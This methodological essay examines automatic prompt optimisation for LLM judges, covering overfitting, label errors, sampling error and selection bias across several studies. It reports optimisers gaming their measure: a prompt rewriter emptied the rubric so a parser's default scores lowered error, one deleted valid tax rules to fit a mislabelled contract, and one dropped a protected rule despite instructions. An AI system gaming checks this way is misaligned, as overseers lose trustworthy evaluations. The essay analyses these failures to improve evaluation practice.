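Here W is the number of prompts kept, k is the number of new versions of each, and c is at most 1 if every prompt gets its own items. The formula applies to measures that average over items, such as accuracy, but not to rank correlation. With W = 4, k = 3 and δ = 5%, ruling out a drop of more than 20 percentage points takes 145 items per round, and ruling out a drop of more than 5 points takes 2,308. Few projects have that many human ratings, so SPLICE reuses old scores.

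Freezing a section does not guarantee that the judge will keep following it. In a test on classifying film reviews, Acharya and colleagues froze a rule that lowered measured accuracy whenever the model followed it. The rule's wording stayed the same, but the model's compliance fell from 96.5% to 66.8% as SPLICE rewrote the sections around it. When the rule could be edited, the optimiser gained about ten points of accuracy by sacrificing it, even when told not to edit it. In the same way, a judge could come to follow a rule such as "the log may be wrong" less often if the tuning set contained few misleading logs.

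### The "default high" rule

The optimised rubric for HelpSteer2 includes an instruction to "default high". The judge may give a 3 only if it can name a specific claim that is both clearly wrong and central to the answer. Otherwise it must give a 4. Acharya and colleagues present this as protection against scores that are too low.

Rank correlation doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, so the rule can help only by changing which answers are tied and which are ranked above others. Suppose people give five answers the scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, and a judge that deducts points for trivial faults gives them 4, 3, 4, 3 and 2. If tied answers share the average of their ranks, ρ ≈ 0.75. A judge that ignores the trivial faults gives 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2, and ρ = 1.

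If people had minded those faults and given 4, 3, 4, 3 and 2 themselves, the correlations would swap, to 1 for the fussy judge and 0.75 for the one with the "default high" rule. The rule therefore works when small faults don't matter to the raters or when most of the answers are good. In the first case, the prompt reflects something about what people want, which should hold for other answers too. In the second, it reflects how people's scores are distributed in this dataset, so it could fail on answers from a weaker chatbot.

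The new rubric's "name a central error" is a real criterion that a person could apply to any answer, while "default high" is a guess to use when the evidence is unclear. We can't tell from the published results how much each contributes, but two tests could show it. The first is to merge the 3s with the 4s in the starting rubric's scores. If that raised the correlation as much as the new rubric did, the gain would not reflect better assessment of individual answers. The second is to compare the rubrics on a sample with equal numbers of answers at each human score.

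Some of the other changes in the optimised rubric concern how the judge should arrive at an overall score, for example by not lowering it when an answer is short or simple. According to the paper, the judge gives this score in addition to rating the five qualities, but the measure of agreement with people covers only those five. The search therefore did not test these rules directly, though they may be sensible.

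Jia and colleagues searched for prompts that made scores more consistent, a different aim, and the search produced the opposite default. Their Tool Calling prompt contains the instruction "default to lower score". A fixed rule for borderline cases can make scores more repeatable whether it favours the higher or the lower score.

### Automatic search on judges of agent runs

Some direct evidence comes from trajectory judges. Besides the GEPA results on Agent GPA, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft had an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite the prompts of their judge for web agents. Its goal was to raise kappa on the 140 human-labelled development runs without increasing the share of failures that the judge passed. The system automatically undid any change that increased this share, and another agent checked that the new prompts didn't contain memorised examples.

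In the first experiment, the team deleted the prompts, roughly 2,000 lines in all, but kept the surrounding program, which already divided the judging into stages. The team also gave the agent its general design principles. The agent reached a kappa of around 0.55 in about a day, whereas a human expert had needed three weeks and 32 experiments to reach about 0.7. The paper describes the agent's result as roughly 70% of the expert's quality, although by these kappas it is closer to 80%.

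The expert made large gains by turning several disagreements into one general rule. For example, after seeing the judge fail runs because an agent had not distinguished an apartment from a rental unit, the expert told the judge to separate nitpicks from critical failures. The agent searching for a prompt mostly adjusted thresholds or tightened the wording for individual cases.

In the second experiment, the agent started from the expert's finished prompts and improved on them. One change had the judge consider whether a reasonable user would find the result useful, which corrected the verdicts on more than ten runs that the judge had wrongly failed. The most effective change was to the program, which now passed the judge's rubric score on to the final verdict. If that score was at least 95%, the judge had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. This closely resembles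 SPLICE's rule about naming a central error. Rosset and colleagues also limited wrong passes, which made it harder for the agent to raise agreement just by making the judge more lenient. SPLICE's search had no such limit.

The record of this second search also shows how chance can mislead an optimiser. The agent made 11 attempts. The sixth produced a high kappa, and the agent rejected the next two changes because they scored lower. For the ninth attempt, it reran the judge with the prompt unchanged. Kappa was 0.64, at the bottom of the range for identical prompts, so the sixth score had been lucky. The agent then retried the change from the eighth attempt and kept it. An optimiser that reuses old scores, as SPLICE does, would not normally rerun an unchanged prompt, so one lucky score could block real improvements for the rest of the search.

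The limit on wrong passes was also sensitive to chance. The agent undid two changes because the judge wrongly passed 5.88% of the runs in which people thought the web agent had worked badly. The published rates imply that there were only 34 such runs, so 5.88% is two runs, and a single wrong pass would have been about 3%. The judge's verdicts vary from one reading to the next, so a difference of one run is weak grounds for rejecting a change.

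All of these kappas come from the 140 runs that guided the search, not from a held-out set. The 70% figure also depends on the program the expert had built. An agent that had to design the stages as well as write the prompts might have done much worse.

By the end, the judge's instructions were so long, at about 1,800 lines, that the judge sometimes ignored rules in them. The agent partly solved this by making the judge list the relevant rules in its reply before giving a verdict. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by telling the model that rewrites the prompt to work from the errors but to revise existing text where possible, and not to pile up "supplementary rules" at the end.

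## Judges tuned on a few dozen examples: code quality and drug discovery

Rosset and colleagues had 140 labelled runs for their search, and Acharya and colleagues compared prompts on 400 rated answers. Many teams have far fewer examples. Two papers from August and September 2026 describe judges tuned on 15 and 20 examples. One judge rates source code, and the other rates answers from an AI agent for drug discovery. Both papers give enough detail to convert their percentages back into counts.

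### From 15 directories to 54

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running automatic prompt optimisers on contract review and code assessment. The code judge reads a directory of source code, usually ten to fifty files, and rates its quality from 1 to 5. Its scores exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54.

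The second figure includes the tuning directories, so it understates the fall. The judge matched 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, which leaves 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%. (The paper elsewhere gives the size of the tuning set as 10. In that case the judge matched 8 of the 10 and 20 of the other 44, or 45%.)

Overfitting is the obvious explanation, but the source of the labels also changed. Senior engineers scored only 15 directories, apparently the same 15, and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. The judge therefore did well on the directories labelled by people and badly on those labelled by a model. Wahi acknowledges this weakness and says the alternative was having no benchmark.

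A rough calculation shows how much errors in the model's labels could affect the judge's measured agreement. An average error of 0.3 points means the labelling model gave the engineers' exact score at least 70% of the time. Suppose it matched the engineers on exactly 70% of the other 39 directories, and the judge matched them on 80%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 56% of directories, and they would make the same mistake on at most another 6%. The judge would then match 56–62% of the model's labels, well above the observed 41%.

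However, the labelling model's error of 0.3 was measured on the same directories that Wahi used to tune it, so it may do worse on new ones. If the labelling model gave the score engineers would give on only half of the other 39 directories, the judge would match 40–50% of the labels even if the judge itself were no worse. The published results don't show whether the judge or the labels got worse. Engineers could find out by scoring some of the 39 directories themselves.

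### Six rounds of revision

Wahi's judge scored code too high. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would eventually crash because it kept allocating memory without releasing it, while an expert gave the service 1. It also gave 4 to an interface component that never closed its event subscriptions, while an expert gave the component 2. It praised other code's error handling as "defensive" when that code silently discarded every error.

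Most of the revisions tried to correct this generosity. The paper reports percentages and mean errors, which convert to the following counts.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 | 37 |
| 3 | Limit on the score of code that leaks memory | 25 | 37 |
| 4 | Instructions to check the code step by step | 24 | 35 |
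| 5 | Limit on the score of code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 39 |
| 6 | Reason before the score | 28 | 31 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing and that only the change of order worked. The first claim is fair for rounds 2 to 5, whose results are all within two directories of the starting prompt's. Wahi reports that repeating an unchanged evaluation typically moves a result by up to one case, so the small declines are not evidence that the new wording did harm.

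Round 6 has the best results on both measures, but the paper exaggerates the gain. It reports an increase of 9.3 percentage points, or five directories, by comparing round 6 with round 5, the worst of the six. The worst of several results is usually partly bad luck, so the next one tends to be better even if nothing has changed. The gain is three directories over the starting prompt and about four over the average of the first five rounds.

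A net gain of three could mean that the judge corrected three scores and spoiled none, or corrected 13 and spoiled ten. The first would be much stronger evidence, but Wahi doesn't report how many scores changed in each direction, or how many of the new matches were with the engineers' scores rather than the model's. It is also unclear whether the revisions responded to mistakes on all 54 directories. If they did, there was no held-out set.

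The four failed revisions are also a narrow test of rubric wording. Two each addressed a single kind of defect. If only two of the 54 directories leaked memory, a perfect rule about leaks could add at most two exact matches. Exact matching also gives no credit for partial corrections. Capping the leaking service's score at 2 would reduce the judge's error from three points to one, but the score would still not match the expert's 1. Other teams, including Shahidi and colleagues, have gained from new wording.

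### Asking for the reason before the score

Wahi's explanation for round 6 is that a language model writes its reply one token at a time, so it can use the reason when choosing the score if the reason comes first. Otherwise, it picks a number and then writes a justification for it.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, used 25 sets of generated dialogues to test whether a judge's scores depend on whether it gives the score or the reasons first. Their judges rated each set from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning severe problems. With one version of GPT-4, the average rating was 3.26 when the score came first and 5.34 when the reasons came first, although the reasons were similar. With a newer version of GPT-4, the order made almost no difference. They did not compare the ratings with human ones, so the experiment does not show which order is more accurate.

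In the first case, the judge became stricter when it gave its reasons first. The same effect could explain Wahi's result, because a judge that is too generous will move closer to the reference scores if it becomes stricter about everything, even if it gets no better at telling good code from bad. Wahi could test this by lowering all the score-first judge's ratings by a fixed amount and checking whether that reduces the error as much as changing the order did. Reporting rank correlation would also help, because a uniform shift doesn't affect it.

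Evidence from comparisons with human ratings is mixed. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated with human ones at least as well when it had to explain them, whether the explanation came before or after the rating. An explanation written after the rating can't influence it, so in that case the model must have responded to something else, such as the request for an explanation.

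Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used a judge to rate short texts from 0 to 2 on qualities such as fluency. Contrary to Wahi's finding, the judge agreed more with people when it gave the score first. They could then stop each reply after the score, cutting replies from about 150 tokens to 10. They don't report agreement for the other order, so the size of the difference is unknown.

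*AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on mobile network security, deliberately has its judge give four scores before a short rationale, so that the rationale can't influence the scores. Wahi wants that influence, and *AutoSec-RAN* doesn't test whether preventing it helps.

The type of task may explain some of these differences. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most when the judge compared answers to maths and coding problems. It helped little with safety or knowledge questions, and sometimes made the verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. A judge needs more reasoning to find a memory leak, which requires following what the code does, than to notice a clumsy sentence.

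How much reasoning helps a judge also depends on the model and the rubric. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that small Qwen 3 models were about ten percentage points more accurate with reasoning, for less than twice the computation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured judges' consistency rather than their agreement with people. On its harder items, weaker models often became much less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or slightly better. According to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), reasoning helps less when the prompt already contains detailed criteria.

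None of these studies tested the order on trajectories. A judge that has to check five conditions over 40 steps would probably benefit from writing down its findings before it gives a score, but one that only has to see whether a drawer is open in the last frame might not. The order may also matter less for models that reason before their visible reply. Researchers with labelled runs can test both orders with one extra pass instead of relying on a general rule.

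### The prompt that won without a rubric

Changing the order of the reply can also break the program that reads it, and an optimiser may then reward a prompt for an error in the scoring code. In an early version of Wahi's system, the model that rewrote the prompt replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria or format to follow, the judge wrote prose without scores. The scoring program couldn't read these replies, so it silently entered a 3 for every quality.

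The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the optimiser selected the broken prompt as the best. Only a human check revealed the problem. The invented scores below show how this can happen.

| Directory | People | Working judge | Default score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

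The working judge ranks the directories exactly as people do but scores each one a point too high. The default score does not depend on the code, yet it has lower error because it is closer to the middle of the human scores.

Researchers can guard against this by calculating the error of a constant score before tuning. The constant with the lowest mean absolute error is the median of the human scores, and a useful judge should beat it. Wahi's original judge, with an error of 0.96, was less accurate than giving everything a 3.

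The same thing can happen with pass-or-fail verdicts. If the scoring program records every unreadable reply as a fail, a prompt that produces only unreadable replies acts like a judge that fails every run. On a hard task its accuracy can be high, but its kappa is zero.

A scoring program can also misread a judge's clear replies. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) used a judge to label a small model's answers to factual questions. The program that read the judge's replies searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it counted every wrong answer as right. The first results contained 190 correct answers, ten retractions and no incorrect answers. The researchers knew this was impossible because they had read some of the wrong answers themselves. They had saved the transcripts, so after fixing the program they only had to rerun the judge,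 which took minutes.

Errors in the scoring code can also penalise good prompts. In another of Wahi's cases, an optimiser changed the requested format from a single JSON object to a list. The agent's answers contained the right classifications, but the scoring program crashed on the list. The system then either stopped or scored the prompt 0% and discarded it, depending on how it handled the crash.

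*AutoSec-RAN* handles unreadable replies more safely. It retries the judge up to three times, then leaves the item out instead of giving it a default score. That works for a fixed prompt, but an optimiser could still exploit it. Suppose a judge scores 25 of 54 items correctly, or 46%. If a new prompt makes its replies unreadable on ten of the items it got wrong, its measured agreement rises to 25 of 44, or 57%, even though it still gets only 25 items right.

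It is therefore better to count unreadable replies as mistakes during tuning and to record their number separately, so that a person can tell a formatting problem from bad judgement. Wahi's later system also tests each edit before using it and rejects any that changes the output format. Neither measure catches a correctly formatted reply with no content. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that judges of code comments sometimes returned such replies, and that the rate depended on the model, language and prompt.

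### A wrong label and a deleted rule

A default value also corrupted some of Wahi's human labels. People had reviewed contract clauses and recorded whether each broke a rule. The program that turned their reviews into labels looked for a particular piece of text in each record. If it was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer had written that it was not.

One of the affected contracts lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required. The contract-review agent correctly reported the omission, but the system counted the report as a false alarm because the contract was labelled as having no problem. The optimiser traced the supposed mistake to the agent's tax rules and removed them, which raised measured agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at reviewing contracts.

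The optimiser here was changing an agent's prompt, but the same can happen with a judge's. Suppose 20 tuning runs of the dishwasher robot include three in which the door is slightly open. The judging prompt has a rule that such a door isn't closed, so the judge fails all three. If the labels wrongly pass two of them, the judge matches only one of the three labels. Without the rule, it would pass all three runs and match two labels, which raises measured accuracy by one run in 20, or five percentage points.

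Random mistakes would rarely have this effect. If each label had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least two of these three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A faulty program is more dangerous because it makes the same mistake on similar runs. For example, if the rating form recorded an empty box as a pass, and raters tended to explain doubtful cases in the comments instead of ticking a box, the doubtful runs would be the ones with wrong labels.

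Small tuning sets are also vulnerable to random labelling mistakes. Many rules change the verdict on only one run, so a single wrong label can make removing a rule look like an improvement. With 20 such rules, each affecting a different run, and a 5% labelling error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of those runs is mislabelled.

A rule that affects no items in the tuning set has even less protection. Wahi's system keeps any approved edit that doesn't lower the measured pass rate, so an optimiser could delete the rule without changing the score. Fifteen directories are unlikely to include every serious defect that a code judge should detect.

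In Wahi's case, reading the human reviewers' comments would have revealed the faulty label. Researchers who can't recheck every label could check those on which the judge and people disagree, since these are the ones an optimiser will act on. Any edit that removes a rule deserves particular attention, because it may be fitting the prompt to a faulty label rather than dropping a rule that people never wanted.

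### Eight exemplars for a drug-discovery judge

The second case has better labels because five people scored every item. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) built a judge for ChatInvent, an agent that AstraZeneca uses to design molecules and plan how to make them. ChatInvent passes each request to specialised agents, which run chemistry software and return an answer.

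The judge receives the question, the answer, notes on what the answer should contain, and the agent's actual and expected tool calls. It sees more of the trajectory than a judge of chatbot answers would. It rates completeness, relevance, clarity of structure and whether the agent stayed within its intended role, each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

The five raters, all researchers in AI for chemistry, scored answers to 30 questions. They agreed fairly well on completeness, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.63, but kappa was only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three qualities. One rater, when scoring the agent's role, judged that the agent had done too little in 1 of the 30 answers, while another judged that it had in 13. The team used the majority vote as the reference and took the lowest score when there was a tie.

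Granqvist and colleagues used 20 of the 30 questions for tuning and the other ten for testing. They measured agreement as

A = 1 − mean |h − p|,

where h is the human score and p is the judge's. A difference of one step therefore earns half credit. Tuning raised A from 0.800 to 0.862.

The team used LabeledFewShot, a tool in the programming library DSPy. The tool puts a sample of labelled examples in the prompt without testing whether they help, according to *BootstrapFewShot family*, a page of DSPy's documentation. By default, DSPy's source code draws the sample at random from a fixed starting point. The paper describes this as optimisation, but there was no search. The judge's final prompt contains eight of the 20 tuning examples.

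The team reports only one tuned prompt, so the choice of prompt adds no selection bias. However, the team used all 30 questions to choose its judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from four candidates. That could slightly inflate the scores of both the original and tuned prompts, but it doesn't favour the tuned one.

### What changed on the ten test questions

Ten questions with four ratings each give 40 scores. An agreement of 0.800 corresponds to 32 points out of 40, and 0.862 to 34.5. The difference of 2.5 points equals five scores each moving one step closer to the human scores. If some scores moved further away, more than five moved closer.

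Part of a difference that small could come from the judge's inconsistency between runs. When the team ran the untuned judge three times on the same answers, its scores had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.91. If two runs would agree on half of the scores by chance, that kappa means they differ on about 4.5% of scores, or about two out of 40. The exemplars probably did change the judge's behaviour, but another run could easily give a gain of four or six steps.

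The starting score of 0.800 on the ten test questions is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. On all 30 questions, the untuned judge differed from the majority on 16 scores, always by one step. That is a loss of 8 points out of 120, so its agreement was 0.933. A score of 0.800 on the test questions is also a loss of 8 points, but out of 40, so all 16 differences would have to fall on those ten questions. This is very unlikely under a random split.

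The two results may come from different procedures. The 16 differences are based on the majority verdict of three runs of the judge, while the tuning test may have used a single run. The definition of A also refers to the score of "the human annotator", so the team may have compared the judge with each rater separately, although the abstract describes a comparison with the majority vote. If the untuned judge's agreement with the majority was 0.933, tuning had much less room to improve it than the figure of 0.800 suggests.

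The test questions were not entirely new either. The team had written 20 questions, used a language model to rephrase each one four times, from very formal to slang, and filled in the names of molecules at random. The 30 rated questions came from the resulting 100, so some were versions of the same question. If the 30 had been drawn and split at random, about three of the ten test questions would have had another version among the eight exemplars.

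This matters less for the team's main use of the judge, scoring the other 70 questions from the same collection. Those questions would contain similar near-duplicates, so the test resembles that use. The test is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy on new kinds of request. The team used the untuned judge for a separate set of 38 questions, which included impossible and unethical requests.

### The bias on completeness

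The untuned judge differed from the human raters on seven of the 30 completeness scores and was stricter each time. In four of these cases, the agent had left out a column showing how similar each new molecule was to the original. The judge deducted half a point because the notes on what the answer should contain listed this column. The raters still called the answers complete, though in two cases their comments mentioned the missing column.

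The raters apparently asked whether the answer was useful, while the judge checked it against the list. The team could have addressed four of the seven differences directly by saying in the notes that the column was optional. Exemplars convey this less directly, because the judge has to infer from a few scored answers which omissions people don't mind.

Tuning reduced the average completeness bias from −0.12 to −0.08. These figures correspond to seven and five one-step differences over 30 questions, so they must include the tuning questions. Eight of the tuning questions were in the prompt with their human scores, so the judge could have eliminated two differences by copying those scores, without becoming less strict on new answers.

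The remaining bias affects the team's results for the agent. The tuned judge rated 43% of the other 70 answers complete, 39% partially complete and the rest incomplete. If it was one step too strict on one in six of these answers, as it was on the 30 rated questions, about 12 of the 70 scores are too low. If all 12 answers were rated partially complete but should have been rated complete, the share of complete answers would rise to 60%.

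The judge's comments were still useful for finding a fault in the agent. The judge rated 33 of the 63 answers with fully correct tool calls as less than complete. Granqvist and colleagues found that the agent often ran the right software but left the results out of its answer, most commonly the location of the file containing the new molecules. A developer can confirm this by reading the answer, without relying on the judge's score.

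## What a few hundred human ratings can establish

Wahi's code judge matched 12 of its 15 tuning labels, or 80%. A judge that matches 160 of 200 labels has the same score, but is much less likely to have reached it by luck. Simple calculations show how much less likely, and how easily researchers can mislead themselves by trying many prompts on the same 200 ratings.

### Sampling error

Suppose a judge would agree with people on a share p of all the runs it might ever score. On a random sample of n runs, the observed agreement varies around p with a standard error of

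SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.8 and n = 200, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 points, of the true value. Halving this margin takes four times as many runs, so it is 11 points for 50 runs and just under 3 for 800.

For 12 matches out of 15, this formula gives a range of 60% to 100%, which can't be right, since a judge with 100% agreement would not have missed three. A better method, the Wilson interval, includes every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that p. It runs from about 55% to 93%, so on balanced pass-or-fail labels the judge could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

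Measures that use only some of the runs are less certain. If 40 of the 200 runs succeeded, recall depends on those 40 alone, and a recall of 80% has a margin of about 12 points. Kappa is also less certain than accuracy, because its formula divides by 1 − Pe. With 80% agreement and equal numbers of passes and fails, kappa is 0.60 with a margin of about 0.11. If agreement is still 80% but people and the judge each pass only 20% of runs, kappa is 0.38 with a margin of at least 0.17.

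### The best of 20 equally good prompts

Suppose researchers try 20 prompts, each of which truly agrees with human ratings 80% of the time. The prompts' scores on 200 runs will still vary by chance, and the highest will almost certainly be above 80%.

The score of prompt i is 80% + SE × zᵢ, where SE is the standard error of 2.8 points and zᵢ roughly follows a standard normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 values of z fall below m is Φ(m)²⁰, where Φ(m) is the chance that a given one does. This equals one half when Φ(m) = 0.966, so the median of the highest value is 1.82. Its mean is slightly greater, at 1.87. Multiplying the mean by the standard error gives a selection bias of 5.3 points, so the researchers would typically report 85% for a prompt whose true agreement is 80%.

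In practice the errors are not independent, because every prompt scores the same runs and a blurred video may mislead all of them. To allow for this, split each error into a shared part u and a separate part vᵢ:

zᵢ = √ρ × u + √(1 − ρ) × vᵢ,

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together, so it has no effect on which prompt wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate part causes selection bias, which is therefore

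bias = e × SE × √(1 − ρ),

where e is the average highest value among that many independent normal variables. With 20 prompts and ρ = 0.5, the bias is 3.7 points.

| Prompts tried | e | Bias, 200 runs, ρ = 0 | Bias, 200 runs, ρ = 0.5 | Bias, 50 runs, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
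| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Researchers can estimate ρ from their own results. If d is the share of runs on which exactly one of two equally good prompts is right, then d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), and the bias becomes e × √(d / 2n). At ρ = 0.5, two prompts would differ on 32 of the 200 runs. Small edits of one prompt might differ on only 20 runs, which would lower the bias for 20 prompts to about 3 points.

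*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that a noisy criterion can cause overfitting when researchers choose between models, as well as when they train one. Even a criterion that is unbiased for each model can therefore overstate the quality of the model selected. The paper notes that this applies to any selection that optimises a criterion on a finite sample.

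### Ten exemplar prompts for a conversation judge

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) chose their judging prompts this way in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. In that October study, they trained a model to play the human user in conversations with an AI assistant. One judge fails a conversation if the simulated user copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's replies.

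The team hand-labelled 15 conversations with each of these three faults and 15 good ones. They assembled ten prompts with different examples, scored each on the remaining conversations and kept the best, which judged 85% of them correctly. The team reports no test on new conversations.

If each prompt contained four exemplars, as seems likely from the published template, 56 conversations remained for scoring. If the ten prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a best score of 85% would be typical of prompts with a true accuracy of about 79%, or 76% if the errors were independent. The best score would overstate accuracy by less if some prompts were better than others. Even for a single prompt chosen in advance, a score of 85% on 56 conversations would have an interval from about 73% to 92%.

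With the winning prompt, the judge made no mistakes on good conversations, but only 14 of those remained. A judge that wrongly failed 19% of good conversations would still have a 5% chance of getting all 14 right. All the mistakes were on faulty conversations, and the judge must have passed about one in five of those. A program checks for verbatim copying before the judge reads the conversation, so some of these errors would do no harm in training.

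For another experiment, the team needed a judge that could tell a real conversation from a simulated one. The best of ten prompts picked the real one 71% of the time. If the team scored the prompts on about 50 pairs, the best of ten prompts that guessed at random would score about 61% on average. The judge was therefore probably better than chance, but its true accuracy could easily be nearer 60% than 70%. Training a simulator with the judge as a reward made it less convincing. It fooled at least one of three detectors in 24.5% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for a simulator that had no reward for sounding natural.

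### Comparing two prompts

When two prompts score the same runs, their agreement with the human ratings can differ only because of runs that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 20 such runs out of 200, and the new prompt is right on 13 of them and the old one on 7, so the new prompt's agreement is 3 percentage points higher. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 20 runs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 26% of the time (exact McNemar test, p = 0.26).

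A split of 14 to 6 would give p = 0.12. The split would need to reach 15 to 5, where p = 0.04, to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Treating the two percentages as if they came from separate samples would be worse, giving p = 0.45 for the 13-to-7 split, because it does not account for the prompts agreeing on 180 runs.

Detecting a small improvement takes a large sample. If two prompts score 10% of runs differently and one is truly 3 percentage points better, a test needs about 870 runs for an 80% chance of a significant result. Wahi's best prompt matched three more of the 54 labels than the starting prompt did. Even if it corrected three scores and introduced no new errors, p would be 0.25.

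The test also assumes that the researchers chose both prompts before scoring these runs. If they chose the new prompt from several candidates because it did best on the same 200 runs, its 13 successes partly reflect the luck that got it chosen, and the true p-value is higher than the calculated one.

### Several runs of the same task

The formulas so far treat the 200 runs as independent. Agent benchmarks often contain several attempts at each task, and a judge that misunderstands a task may misjudge all of them. With m runs per task, the effective number of runs is

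n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where r is the correlation between the judge's errors on two runs of the same task. If the 200 runs cover 50 tasks with four runs each and r = 0.5, they carry as much information as 80 independent runs. The margin for 80% agreement grows from 5.5 points to 8.8. If r is 0.2, the effective number is 125.

The 931 phone runs in MobileJudgeBench cover 289 tasks, about 3.2 runs per task, so at r = 0.5 they would carry about as much information as 440 independent runs. For a fixed number of ratings, rating one run each of many tasks is therefore better than rating many runs of a few. Researchers who already have repeated runs can compute the margin by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs, which accounts for r without estimating it.

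### Sampling accepted and rejected runs separately

A random sample may also contain too few of the runs that matter most. If a judge accepts 5% of runs as training data, 200 random runs will include only about ten accepted ones, which is too few to measure how often an accepted run is really a failure.

The *CUA-Universe* team avoided this by drawing 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs for each of 16 desktop applications. Each group then has a known size, but the sample no longer has the same mix as the full collection. The team corrected for this by weighting each group by its true share. If the judge accepts a share a of all runs, then

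agreement = a × (share of accepted runs that people also passed) + (1 − a) × (share of rejected runs that people also failed).

People agreed with 99.0% of the judge's acceptances and 94.8% of its rejections. The judge's acceptance rate was between 46% and 59% in every application, so the weights hardly changed the overall agreement, which was 97.0% with them and 96.9% without.

The weights would matter much more for a judge that accepted few runs. Suppose people agreed with the same shares of acceptances and rejections, but the judge accepted only 10% of runs. In the sample, the judge would have accepted 475 of the 500 successes, a recall of 95%. In the full collection, accepted successes would make up 9.9% of all runs and rejected successes 4.7%, so the true recall would be 68%. Without the weights, an optimiser using such a sample would also tune the prompt for the wrong mix of runs.

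People found 5 errors in 480 accepted runs, which gives an estimated error rate of 1.0%, with a 95% interval that extends to about 2.4%. The team mistakes this estimate for an upper limit when it concludes that at most 1.0% of its training runs have wrong labels. Results for single applications are much less certain. In 12 of the 16 applications, people found no errors among the 30 accepted runs in each, but a true error rate of nearly 10% would still produce that result 5% of the time.

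### What the ratings stand for

A larger sample makes the measured agreement more precise, but it can't show whether the ratings are the right target. In *CUA-Universe*, people labelled 406 of the 480 rejected runs as partial successes, and the team counted these as failures. That suits a filter for training data, which should reject half-finished work. If partial successes counted as successes, weighted agreement would fall from 97% to about 58% with no change in any verdict or label.

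Disagreement between raters also makes prompts harder to compare. Suppose a single rater is wrong on 10% of runs, independently of the judge. A judge that is right on a share A of runs then matches the rater on

A × 0.9 + (1 − A) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.8A

of them. A true difference of 5 points between two prompts shrinks to 4, so detecting it takes roughly half as many runs again.

A sensible design collects one rating for most runs and three for a random subset. With 600 ratings and a judge that is right 85% of the time, rating 600 runs once each gives a margin of about 4 points for A, after correction for the raters' errors. Rating 200 runs three times each and taking the majority vote gives a margin of 5.5 points. But the correction requires an estimate of how often raters are wrong, which researchers can get only by having several people rate some of the same runs.

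If one person rates everything, researchers can't separate that person's habits from what people in general would think. Tuning may produce a prompt that fails every run in which the robot hesitates, because this rater dislikes hesitation. That prompt would still score well on held-out ratings from the same person. The iOSWorld judge's kappa varied so much between annotators that the choice of rater may matter more than most changes to the prompt.

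A rater's standards can also change while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who used EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's output. The model had to extract well-known people and organisations from tweets, so the evidence concerns short texts, not trajectories. As they graded more outputs, the participants redefined some of their criteria and added others, which the paper calls "criteria drift". Several went back and changed earlier grades. Two participants had graded outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that the task's instructions didn't mention. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

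A person rating 200 runs of the dishwasher robot might pass runs that end with the mug on its side for the first 60 runs, then start failing them. If a tenth of the runs end that way, evenly spread, the person passes 6 and fails 14 for the same outcome. A rule that treats those 20 runs alike can match at most 14 of the labels, so the best possible agreement across all 200 runs is 97%. A random split puts contradictory labels in both the tuning set and the held-out set, where they look like ordinary noise.

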